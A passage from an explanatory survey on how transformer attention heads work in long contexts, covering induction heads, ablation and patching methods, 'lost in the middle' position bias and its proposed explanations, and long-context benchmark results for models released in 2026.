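# Attention heads in long contexts: what they specialise in and how well attention holds up as text grows

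## How attention heads read a long text

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each position, an attention head computes which earlier tokens to read and passes on some information from them for the model to use in its prediction. The number of tokens the model receives is called the context length. The first transformers translated single sentences, whereas some models released in 2026 accept a million tokens. As context lengths have grown, researchers have tried to find out which heads fetch a fact from far back in a text, and whether those heads still do so when the text gets longer.

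### One head, step by step

Suppose a long document contains the sentence "The ferry to Orsa leaves at 6:40", and fifty thousand tokens later a user asks when the ferry leaves. At every position the model keeps a running state, a long list of numbers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This state starts as an encoding of the token alone, and each layer adds to it. By the middle layers, the state at "6:40" probably also contains some information from "ferry" and "Orsa", because heads in earlier layers have copied it there.

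A head at the last token of the question then works as follows.

1. It multiplies the running state at its own position by a learned matrix. The result is the query, a short vector that acts as a search pattern.
2. It multiplies the state at each visible position by another learned matrix, which gives every token a key for the query to match.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by √d, where d is the length of these vectors. This is the score.
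4. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function: weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₘ exp(scoreₘ), where m runs over all visible tokens. The weights are positive and sum to one.
5. It computes a value vector for each token with a third matrix, and adds the values up in proportion to the weights.
6. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the running state at the question's last token.

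Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the core of this for all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training to change it much.

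The exponential in step 4 matters for long texts. It turns scores of 4, 1 and 0 into weights of about 94%, 5% and 2%, so a token that scores three points higher than another gets about twenty times the weight. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Each token's weight therefore depends on the other tokens' scores, and a high score for "6:40" guarantees a high weight only if few other tokens score nearly as well.

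Each layer runs many heads in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, while the running state had 512. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is mathematically the same as each head independently adding its own output to the running state, so it is reasonable to talk about one head's contribution and ask what happens without it.

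### The causal mask and the key-value cache

A model that predicts the next token must not have access to it in advance. The causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The number of tokens a head can attend to therefore grows with position, from one at the first token to 50,000 at the 50,000th.

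Because the mask stops later text from affecting earlier positions, the keys and values at those positions never change, so the model can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. This saves a great deal of computation, but the cache grows with every token, and the model must still compare each new query with every stored key. Most large models now save some of the memory with grouped-query attention. In this method, several query heads share one set of keys and values, as Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *HydraHead*.

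Newer designs shrink the cache further. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI team, 2026) describes a model in which only 12 of 48 attention layers keep a full cache, while the other 36 compress the past into a state of fixed size. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that merging the cached entries of neighbouring tokens, and reading only some of the merged entries, cuts the cache at one million tokens to 10% of what its predecessor DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. Most research on individual heads concerns ordinary attention, where every token keeps its own key. Its findings may not carry over directly to layers that merge or compress tokens, because "the weight on this token" does not mean quite the same thing there.

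### Where a head reads and what it writes

The six steps contain two computations. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes into the running state. Elhage and colleagues named these the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and stressed that which token the head reads from is completely separable from what it moves.

It is easy to forget this when looking at a picture of attention weights. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give a schematic example with two heads that both read the words "Eiffel Tower" in a passage, when the right answer to the question is a person's name, "Yuki". One head puts 30% of its weight there, but its output does nothing for "Yuki". The other puts only 8% there and pushes the model clearly towards the right name. To measure this, they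 multiply the attention weight by the effect of the written vector on the answer's logit, the number from which the model computes a token's probability:

contribution of token j = weightⱼ × (u · W_O vⱼ)

In this formula vⱼ is the value, W_O is the head's output matrix, and u is the direction in the running state that raises the logit of the answer. If W_O vⱼ has almost no component along u, the product is close to zero even when the attention weight is large. When the answer is a literal copy of the word the head reads, the two measures usually agree, so attention weights alone are a decent guide.

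### Short training, long use

Attention takes more computation as texts get longer, so developers usually train a model on short texts first, then extend it to longer ones with much less training. The Alice model was first trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in stretches of about 8,000. Its two extension stages used 50 billion tokens at 32,000 and 240 billion at 256,000, and a final reasoning stage used 280 billion at 128,000. Roughly 97% of its training tokens therefore came in pieces no longer than a long magazine article. DeepSeek-V4's training started at 4,000 tokens and increased to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million.

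A model can also accept texts longer than any it was trained on. In *TuringLLM* (2026), the longest training texts had 128,000 tokens, and the results at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens come from adjusting the position encoding afterwards, without further training. Most models mark position with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys at several fixed frequencies so that the attention score between two tokens reflects the distance between them. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), however, Kimi K3 drops position encoding entirely.

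An attention head that processes 100,000 tokens has usually learned most of its behaviour from texts a small fraction of that length. Testing is needed to show whether that behaviour carries over to longer texts.

### What counts as a specialised head

Researchers call a head specialised for different reasons. It may have a regular attention pattern, such as always reading the previous token. It may write a particular kind of output, such as a copy of whatever it reads. Or the model may fail at some task without it, which makes the head causally necessary for that task. A head can easily have a striking attention pattern but no causal importance.

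*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), an early study of translation models, examined both the attention patterns of heads and their importance. It covered the 48 heads of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. It classed a head as positional if the head's largest weight fell on the same relative position, in practice the word just before or after, at least 90% of the time. A head was syntactic if it found a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the most common distance between the related words. In the English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for that guess. One head in the first layer attended mostly to the rarest words in the sentence.

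Voita and colleagues then added a gate to each head and trained the model further with a penalty on open gates. Closing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, by only 0.15, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to close. The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over other work. When few heads remained, positional heads did start to track syntax as well. The result therefore doesn't prove that most heads are idle, though it gets quoted that way.

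The best-known specialised head in language models is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. If "Orsa" followed "to" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "to" raises the probability of "Orsa". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position, which lets the induction head find positions where the previous token matches the current one.

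Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large ones. Later work has added some causal evidence for larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a sequence-prediction task, while switching off the same number of random heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

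Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined induction in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it completed a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads involved attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which is much looser than literal pattern matching. Kamath and colleagues labelled the heads by their role on that one prompt and did not expect them to play only that role elsewhere.

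### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a component, such as a head, is causally necessary by ablating it, which means disabling it and measuring what the model can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the network. Experiments with either method should also ablate randomly chosen heads for comparison, because removing enough of any model will break it.

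Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, replacing a chosen component's activity with the saved version. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If replacing a component's activity with that from the Louvre run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. For the ferry document, the natural pair would be two copies that differ only in the departure time, so that nothing they share, including their length, could account for a change in the answer.

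Transplanting a component's activity from a run with the right information into a run with the wrong information tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Transplanting in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two heads can each produce the right answer alone, knocking out one has little effect, so a necessity test can miss both.

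Because such backup heads can compensate, a weak ablation result is poor evidence that a head was doing nothing. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components made up for about 70% of what the ablated one had contributed. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to stop the induction in their example, and needed fewer than half as many once they froze the attention of the rest. Patching results also hold only for the kind of prompt tested. Gema and colleagues, for instance, identified their heads on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which doesn't establish what those heads do at 100,000.

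### Needle tests and four senses of robustness

The standard task for such experiments is the needle test, which Gema and colleagues trace to Kamradt (2023). The tester inserts one fact, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asks the model for it, usually varying the text's length and the needle's position. In the literal version, the needle contains the answer word for word. In non-literal versions, the question and the needle share little or no wording, so the model has to infer how they are connected.

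The test quickly shows how much extra training on long texts helps. In *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, one model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens retrieved a needle at 131,072 tokens 20% of the time. After training on 18 billion tokens of long documents, it retrieved the needle 67% of the time.

Such a score measures one thing, whether the answer came out right. A claim that a model's attention is robust to context length can mean any of the following:

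- The answers stay correct as the text grows.
- The attention weight on the evidence holds, so the heads that read the needle keep giving it a similar share.
- The same heads do the work, so a ranking made on short texts also picks out the right heads on long ones.
- Disabling those heads has the same effect at every length.

Attention weight, answer accuracy and the effect of ablating a head can change independently. A model can still answer correctly after a head's attention weight falls sharply, provided the head's output still outweighs competing signals. It can also answer wrongly when the weight is unchanged, if a later layer mishandles that output. Ablating the top-ranked heads can do less and less damage even while their ranking holds, because backup heads compensate for the loss.

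Published studies offer much more evidence about models' answers than about how their attention behaves, especially at the longest lengths. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points to two recent designs. For gated attention, which adds a small gate to each head's output, researchers measured how much weight the first token attracts, but only up to 128,000 tokens. The Kimi K3 report goes up to a million tokens but gives only benchmark scores, so the claim that Kimi K3 is robust at that length rests so far on its answers alone.

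## Why evidence in the middle of a text is used less

The first language models that accepted thousands of tokens did not use all of them equally well. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a list of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models usually answered best when it came first or last and worse when it was in between, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. Researchers now call this effect "lost in the middle" and have proposed several explanations for it.

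### The original experiments

The main task used 2,655 real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The input held 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens each, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer, and the rest were a search system's closest matches to the question among passages that didn't contain it. An output counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers. With 20 passages, the input was about 3,000 tokens long, which is short by current standards.

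Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy when the model had no documents and had to answer from memory, and when it had only the document containing the answer. The percentages of correct answers for the 20-passage version were as follows.

| Model | No documents | Answer document alone | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
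| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

The result people usually quote is from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its accuracy fell by 22 points when the answer document moved from first to tenth place, to slightly below its accuracy when answering from memory. The other three models were more accurate with the documents than from memory at every position, by at least 8 to 20 points depending on the model.

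The curves also differ a lot in shape between models. LongChat's accuracy hardly recovers when the answer document is at the end of the list, while the accuracy of Claude-1.3 and MPT varies by less than five points across all positions. Adding 19 other passages lowered those two models' accuracy much more than a bad position did. Even with the answer document in the best position, Claude-1.3 scored 16 points lower than when it was given that document alone.

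The second task used almost no natural language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random strings and had to return the string paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) dropped to 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens. When Liu and colleagues put the key before the list as well as after it, the same model got everything right. The causal mask probably explains the improvement, because if the key appears only at the end, the states at earlier positions contain nothing about it. However, repeating the question in this way barely changed the curve for the Wikipedia task.

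Several simpler explanations for the U-shaped accuracy curve failed. The curve remained when the other passages were chosen at random, and when Liu and colleagues shuffled them and told the model that the order was random. It also appeared in MPT before instruction training. Standard models and their versions with longer context windows (the maximum input a model accepts) gave nearly identical curves on inputs that fitted both.

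Two results hinted at a cause. The accuracy of Flan-UL2, an encoder-decoder model whose encoder has no causal mask, varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the evidence on inputs within its training length, but followed a U-shaped curve on longer ones. Among the Llama 2 models, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions also showed a U-shaped curve, while the 7-billion-parameter version was more accurate only when the evidence was near the end.

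### A bias that exists before training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that a transformer is biased towards both ends of its input before training. The argument relies on only two parts of the architecture, the causal mask and the running state.

In an untrained network the weights are random, so no query matches any particular key and the scores average about zero. Equal scores give equal attention weights, so the token at position i gives a weight of 1/i to itself and each earlier token. After one layer there is no bias toward any position, because the last token weights them all equally.

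The bias appears in the second layer, where the last token attends to states that already contain averages of earlier tokens. The first token is included in all of those averages, but the last token is included only in its own. With three tokens, two such layers give the first token 61% of the influence on the final state, the second 28% and the third 11%.

For H layers and a long text, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position x, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

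ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

A value of 1 means an equal share. With two or more layers, the function grows without limit towards the start and falls to zero at the end. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, had already proved a more general result that doesn't require equal attention weights. In a network made only of causal attention, with bounded weight matrices, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. This happens whatever the text contains, because softmax never reduces a visible token's weight to exactly zero.

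So the causal mask explains one arm of the U at most. For the other, Chowdhury brings in the residual connection, the usual name for the way each layer adds to the running state. A layer then becomes a mixture: a share 1−α of the state passes through unchanged, and a share α comes from attention. Following all the paths through H such layers gives

ρ(x) = (1−α)^H δ(1−x) + Σᵣ C(H,r) αʳ (1−α)^(H−r) (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r−1)!

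where r, running from 1 to H, is the number of layers in which a path goes through attention, and C(H,r) counts the ways to choose those layers. The first term is a spike at the last token, from the one path that bypasses attention every time.

With 24 layers and α = 0.1, the last token keeps about 8% of the influence, compared with an equal share of 0.05% in a text of 2,048 tokens. A token 1% of the way into the text gets about seven times an equal share, and a token at the midpoint gets about half an equal share.

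Chowdhury calls the middle a "dead zone" with influence of order 1/(H−1)!, but this describes the formula without residual connections much better than the one with them. Residual connections allow paths that go through attention only once. These paths give every position the same influence, which keeps the middle's influence well above zero.

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights, measuring how strongly the final state responds to a small change in each input token. The measured ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from the formula. Removing rotary position encoding made almost no difference, as the theory predicts, because rotating a random vector yields another random vector with the same distribution. Chowdhury then repeated the measurement on the pretrained version, using 200 texts. The U remained, and the ratio between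 its highest and lowest points rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

This is good evidence that a U-shaped influence curve requires neither learning nor rotary encoding, but much weaker evidence about why a trained model answers wrongly. As Chowdhury acknowledges, sensitivity to small changes differs from retrieval accuracy. Finding the same shape before and after training also does not prove that the earlier curve caused the later one, since training could produce a U independently.

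The formula also doesn't fully explain the right-hand arm. In the untrained network, only a single token at the end has an advantage, and in the experiments of Liu and colleagues that token was part of the prompt after the documents. The formula therefore predicts that the last document is in the worst place of all. Chowdhury did find that in the pretrained model the high influence extends back over the final 10 to 15% of the text, which would cover a last document, but that extension came from training.

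### Influence in trained networks

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) applies the same components to trained models and adds position encoding. It computes α separately for each layer, from the size of the running state and the size of what attention adds to it, instead of using one fixed value. In this theory, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start, while a strong residual connection and any position encoding that favours nearby tokens both shift it towards the end.

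They compared the predicted influence curves with measured ones for ten models on three text collections. They measured the error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for a theory with attention alone, 0.60 for one that fixed the mixture at half and half, and 0.09 for theirs. They then made the attention part stronger or weaker in six models, and their theory correctly predicted the direction in which influence moved in all 24 comparisons. This test is more convincing than the close fit because they changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

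Chowdhury objects that the mixing values come from trained networks, so the theory can't separate architecture from learning. This is true, but it probably won't matter to anyone who wants to understand trained models. Two limitations are more serious. Most measurements used texts of 256 tokens, with a check at 2,048, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval accuracy for later work.

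Both theories describe the network as a whole. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, looked at individual layers in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window along a text so that each word occupied every position in turn, and estimated how much the state at each position contributed to predicting the next word.

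In early layers, the last two positions accounted for 30 to 40% of total importance. Their share rose steadily with depth until nearly all the importance was on the final word. The importance of the first two positions peaked in early layers, at over 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and then declined. These patterns hardly changed when the words were scrambled. With 50-word windows, a dip in the middle became visible.

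Late layers may still use early text. A model predicts the next word from the state at the last position, so everything relevant must be there by the final layer. Part of the rise reflects information reaching that position. Still, the rise suggests that anyone trying to correct a bias towards the start should look at early and middle layers as well as late ones.

### The recall that training demands

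Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) offer a different explanation in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*. Some text requires information from anywhere in the context, while much of it depends mainly on what came just before. They propose that the U results from models learning to handle both. To test this, they trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology, using lists of 64 random nouns.

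In free recall, the models had to reproduce the whole list in any order. All three became nearly perfect, and they tended to begin with the first item. In the running span task, they had to give only the last one to seven items, and accuracy was higher for items closer to the end. When Salvatore and colleagues trained models on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models developed a U-shaped accuracy curve when recalling the full list, with lower accuracy for items in the middle. Llama remained almost flawless, but it now started its recall from either end. Continuing a fragment of the list, a task closer to ordinary language modelling, gave the same pattern, with a much smaller U in Llama.

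They also trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes items strictly in order, remembered the start best. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did equally well at every position. This fits the Flan-UL2 result and suggests that the preference for the start depends on one-directional processing as well as on the task. In the GPT-2 models, disrupting the layers with strong attention sinks removed the advantage of early items, and therefore the U-shaped curve, but hardly affected performance on the running span task.

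The free recall result is hard to explain by architecture alone. Those models had the same causal mask and residual connections as any other GPT-2, but they learned to recall the middle of the list nearly perfectly when they were trained on a task that required it. Sixty-four items is a very short context, though, and the same may not be possible at 60,000 tokens.

Salvatore and colleagues go further and describe the U as an optimal adaptation to mixed demands, but their data only partly support this. A model that was optimal at both tasks would recall the entire list, as Llama nearly did, so the U in the GPT-2 models looks more like a compromise forced by limited capacity. They also did not measure how much of each kind of recall real training text requires, and the explanation needs that measurement to apply to commercial models.

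### The bias in attention weights, and how to subtract it

Neither account shows that attention weights cause a model to miss the answer. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Found in the Middle*. They repeated the 20-document task with Vicuna-7B, an open model with a 16,000-token window, and recorded the average attention weight on each document's tokens as the model began its answer. The averages formed a U-shaped curve, higher for documents near the start and end than for those in the middle. The curve kept this shape when they shuffled the documents, so it did not depend on what the documents contained.

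Content mattered too: at the same position, the answer document received more weight than another document did. When the model answered wrongly, its output most resembled a document from the higher-weighted half of the list in 74% of cases. Hsieh and colleagues therefore modelled attention as a sum,

attention to a document at position k ≈ relevance of the document + bias of position k

This simplification fits reasonably well. If the sum is right, the difference in attention between two documents should be similar wherever they are placed. The rank correlation between such differences was 0.76.

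The sum suggests a way to remove the bias.

1. Place a meaningless dummy document at position k and record the attention it receives. Do this for every position.
2. Subtract that value from the attention the real document at position k receives. What remains is an estimate of its relevance, up to a constant.
3. Convert the estimates into target shares with a softmax, so that more relevant documents get more.
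4. Rescale the attention weights on each document's tokens to match its target share, keeping the total over all documents the same.

Hsieh and colleagues applied the last step to every head in the final 16 of the model's 32 layers, because changing earlier layers could make the output unstable. The procedure requires an extra run of the model for each position, so long lists take a lot of computation.

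When the answer document was in the middle of 20, it ranked among the top three in 21% of cases by raw attention and in 68% by attention corrected for positional bias. The model's attention had distinguished the right document from the others, but the bias hid the difference.

Rescaling the weights raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points when the answer document was in the middle of the list, across two models, two datasets and two list lengths. The largest gain came from Tulu-2-7B on questions about invented people, which no model could answer from memory. With the answer document in tenth place of 20, its accuracy rose from 60% to 75%. In some cases, accuracy fell when the answer document came first. Vicuna's accuracy on the Google queries with 20 documents rose from 47% to 56% in the middle but fell from 72% to 66% in first place, so its average improved by only 1.5 points.

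Changing the attention weights improved the answers, which shows that the bias in those weights causes part of the effect. Another part remained after the correction. Vicuna still did 10 points better with the answer in first place than in tenth, and Tulu did 21 points better with it in last place than in the middle. Some of this may come from the early layers, which Hsieh and colleagues did not change, and some from errors in the additive model. A cruder method, which repeatedly reorders the documents by the raw attention they receive, had a higher average accuracy in five of the eight settings.

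The averaging makes individual heads harder to study. The U-shaped curve that Hsieh and colleagues plotted averages attention over 1,024 heads, most of which probably never fetch a fact from a document. A few heads could attend to the right passage at any position without visibly changing the average. Hsieh and colleagues left open which heads would be best to adjust.

### When the curve flattens or changes shape

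Later studies did not always find a U-shaped pattern, especially with inputs of 100,000 tokens or more. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the pattern depends on how full the context window is. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B. They placed the relevant text at the start, middle or end of inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of the window, and asked true-or-false questions.

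The U-shaped accuracy curve was clearest in inputs that filled at most half of the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for text at the end remained stable, while accuracy for text at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it. When the window was full, accuracy was generally higher the closer the evidence was to the end. In a very long prompt, a user who puts the most important document first because of the 2023 results may therefore be putting it in the worst place.

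For each question that required the model to combine several statements, Veseli and colleagues added a simpler question about one of those statements. When the model got the simpler question right, it answered the harder one correctly 72 to 82% of the time, and the position of the statements mattered little. When it got the simpler question wrong, it answered the harder one correctly only 35 to 52% of the time, and accuracy dipped markedly when the statements were in the middle of the text. Most of the effect of position on reasoning therefore seems to arise because the model fails to find the evidence.

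The halfway mark is only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues found almost identical curves for GPT-3.5-Turbo and its 16K version, although 20 passages filled about 70% of the first model's window and less than 20% of the second's. Window size is probably a rough proxy for the text lengths a model often saw in training. Veseli and colleagues suggest that heavier training on short texts could explain why the U is strongest below the halfway mark.

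Misleading passages are another reason the effect is weaker with real search results. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system inserts passages into the prompt, and some of them look relevant but lead the model to a wrong answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that these passages also do the most damage at the start and end of the list. With Qwen 2.5 7B and five passages, the position of the relevant passage changed accuracy by less than four points, while a single strongly misleading passage lowered it by about six.

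With the better search systems, more than 60% of questions had at least one strongly misleading passage among the top ten results. Placing the best-ranked passages in favoured positions therefore tends to put misleading ones there too. Cuconasu and colleagues compared several orderings in four models, and none did significantly better than a random shuffle. They used only five or ten passages, so this is evidence about typical search prompts but only weak evidence about very long ones.

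When a question needs several documents, separating them can also lower accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) placed two to four necessary documents among 20. GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small MPT model generally did better when these documents were next to each other than when others separated them. Summarising every document made accuracy vary less with the documents' positions but lowered overall accuracy in both models, probably because the summaries left out facts needed for the answer.

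It is unclear whether the effect is weaker in larger models. Salvatore and colleagues saw a weaker U in Llama than in the smaller GPT-2 models, but these models differ in design as well as size. In the Llama 2 family, where the designs are more alike, the U appeared only in the larger versions. GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models Liu and colleagues tested but still had a U. The newest models in these accuracy tests date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the tests don't show how strong the effect is in the leading models of late 2026.

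### How the explanations fit together

The explanations largely describe different stages of the same process. The architecture biases an untrained network, training strengthens or corrects that bias, and the result appears in the finished model's attention weights. Hsieh and colleagues named training text, architecture and optimisation as possible causes without settling on one, so their correction is compatible with any mixture of these.

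The two arms of the U probably have different mixtures of causes. Causal processing is a strong candidate for explaining the advantage at the start, which T5 lacks and a recurrent network shares. But a causal mask isn't enough to produce that advantage, since Llama 2 7B has one and showed hardly any such advantage in its answers. Training is the more likely explanation for the advantage at the end, because the untrained bias covers only the last token. Chowdhury's formula depends only on position as a fraction of the text's length, so it predicts the same curve for 1,000 tokens as for 100,000. The shift that Veseli and colleagues observed in long inputs must therefore come from something else, such as position encoding or the scarcity of long texts in training.

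Researchers disagree about how far training can correct the initial bias. Chowdhury argues that models also have more difficulty learning to use the middle, because the training signal for those positions is weakened by the same factor as their influence. Salvatore and colleagues, however, trained models that had no such trouble with 64 items. Both claims can be true, because Chowdhury's applies only to ordinary pretraining and was tested on 2,048 tokens. Resolving the disagreement would require training one architecture on tasks that demand equal recall from every position in a text thousands of tokens long, and measuring both influence and accuracy during training.

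## How accuracy changes as the text gets longer

The best models of 2026 can pick out one passage from nearly a million tokens of text with few mistakes, which models from earlier in the year could not do. Controlled experiments on older models show that adding text can lower accuracy even when a model can still find everything it needs. It is unclear how much this problem affects newer models, because their published scores mostly measure how well they find information, or mix that with other difficulties.

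### What each kind of test measures

Literal needle tests, which a model can pass by matching words, are now too easy to distinguish between good models. According to *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, near-perfect scores on these tests have led people to assume that models handle long texts equally well in general.

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, is a non-literal version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." To answer, a model must know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma counts 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs as requiring outside knowledge, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge as well as trouble with searching. A drop in score when the same pairs appear in longer texts is easier to interpret, because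 the knowledge required stays the same.

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) uses several needles that closely resemble each other. The text is a long conversation in which a user makes the same kind of request several times, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of those requests. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Matching the word "tapirs" finds every poem about them, so the model must also work out the poems' order. After finding the right poem, it only has to copy it.

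GraphWalks requires more work on the text as a whole. The input is a network of links between nodes with random names. In the main task, the model starts at one node and follows the links outward step by step, which is called breadth-first search (BFS). Chroma points out that a longer input means a larger network, so the task itself also gets harder. Another test, Latent List, avoids this by fixing the number of operations on a Python list and varying only the filler. Filler operations that cancelled each other out lowered accuracy more than print statements did.

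### Scores in 2026

OpenAI reports MRCR scores for two ranges of text length, using a version of the test with eight similar needles. The percentages below for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The others, from the spring, come from a compilation by the software vendor CodingFleet.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
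|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

Length still makes a difference, but a much smaller one. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 18 points between the two ranges, and GPT-6 Astra lost 4.

OpenAI reports the best score from any level of reasoning effort. With enough effort, a model can write out candidate passages and compare them before it answers, so a score of 96% doesn't show that its attention heads find the right passage in a single pass.

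Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens, more than twice the later score of Opus 4.7. CodingFleet describes the drop as a deliberate trade-off for honesty. If that is right, part of the drop may come from Opus 4.7 declining to answer more often when unsure, and that part would be weak evidence of how well the model searches.

For GraphWalks, Agentpedia gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The results are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses nodes or includes wrong ones. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. Much of the shortfall seems to come from having to chain many lookups together, because Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on the "parents" task, which asks only for the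 nodes that link directly to a given one.

Developers are hard to compare because they report different tests. OpenAI left the Claude and Gemini columns blank in its MRCR results. The long-context section of Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains only ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores above may already understate what the leading models can do. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which accepts a million tokens according to The News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra in professional and scientific work.

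### Keeping the task the same while the text grows

A model can score perfectly on one long-context benchmark and still lose accuracy on other tests as the text gets longer. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens on Fiction.live, a test of story comprehension, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 90.6%. Three months later, Chroma published tests of 18 models, including o3, and accuracy fell with length in every experiment.

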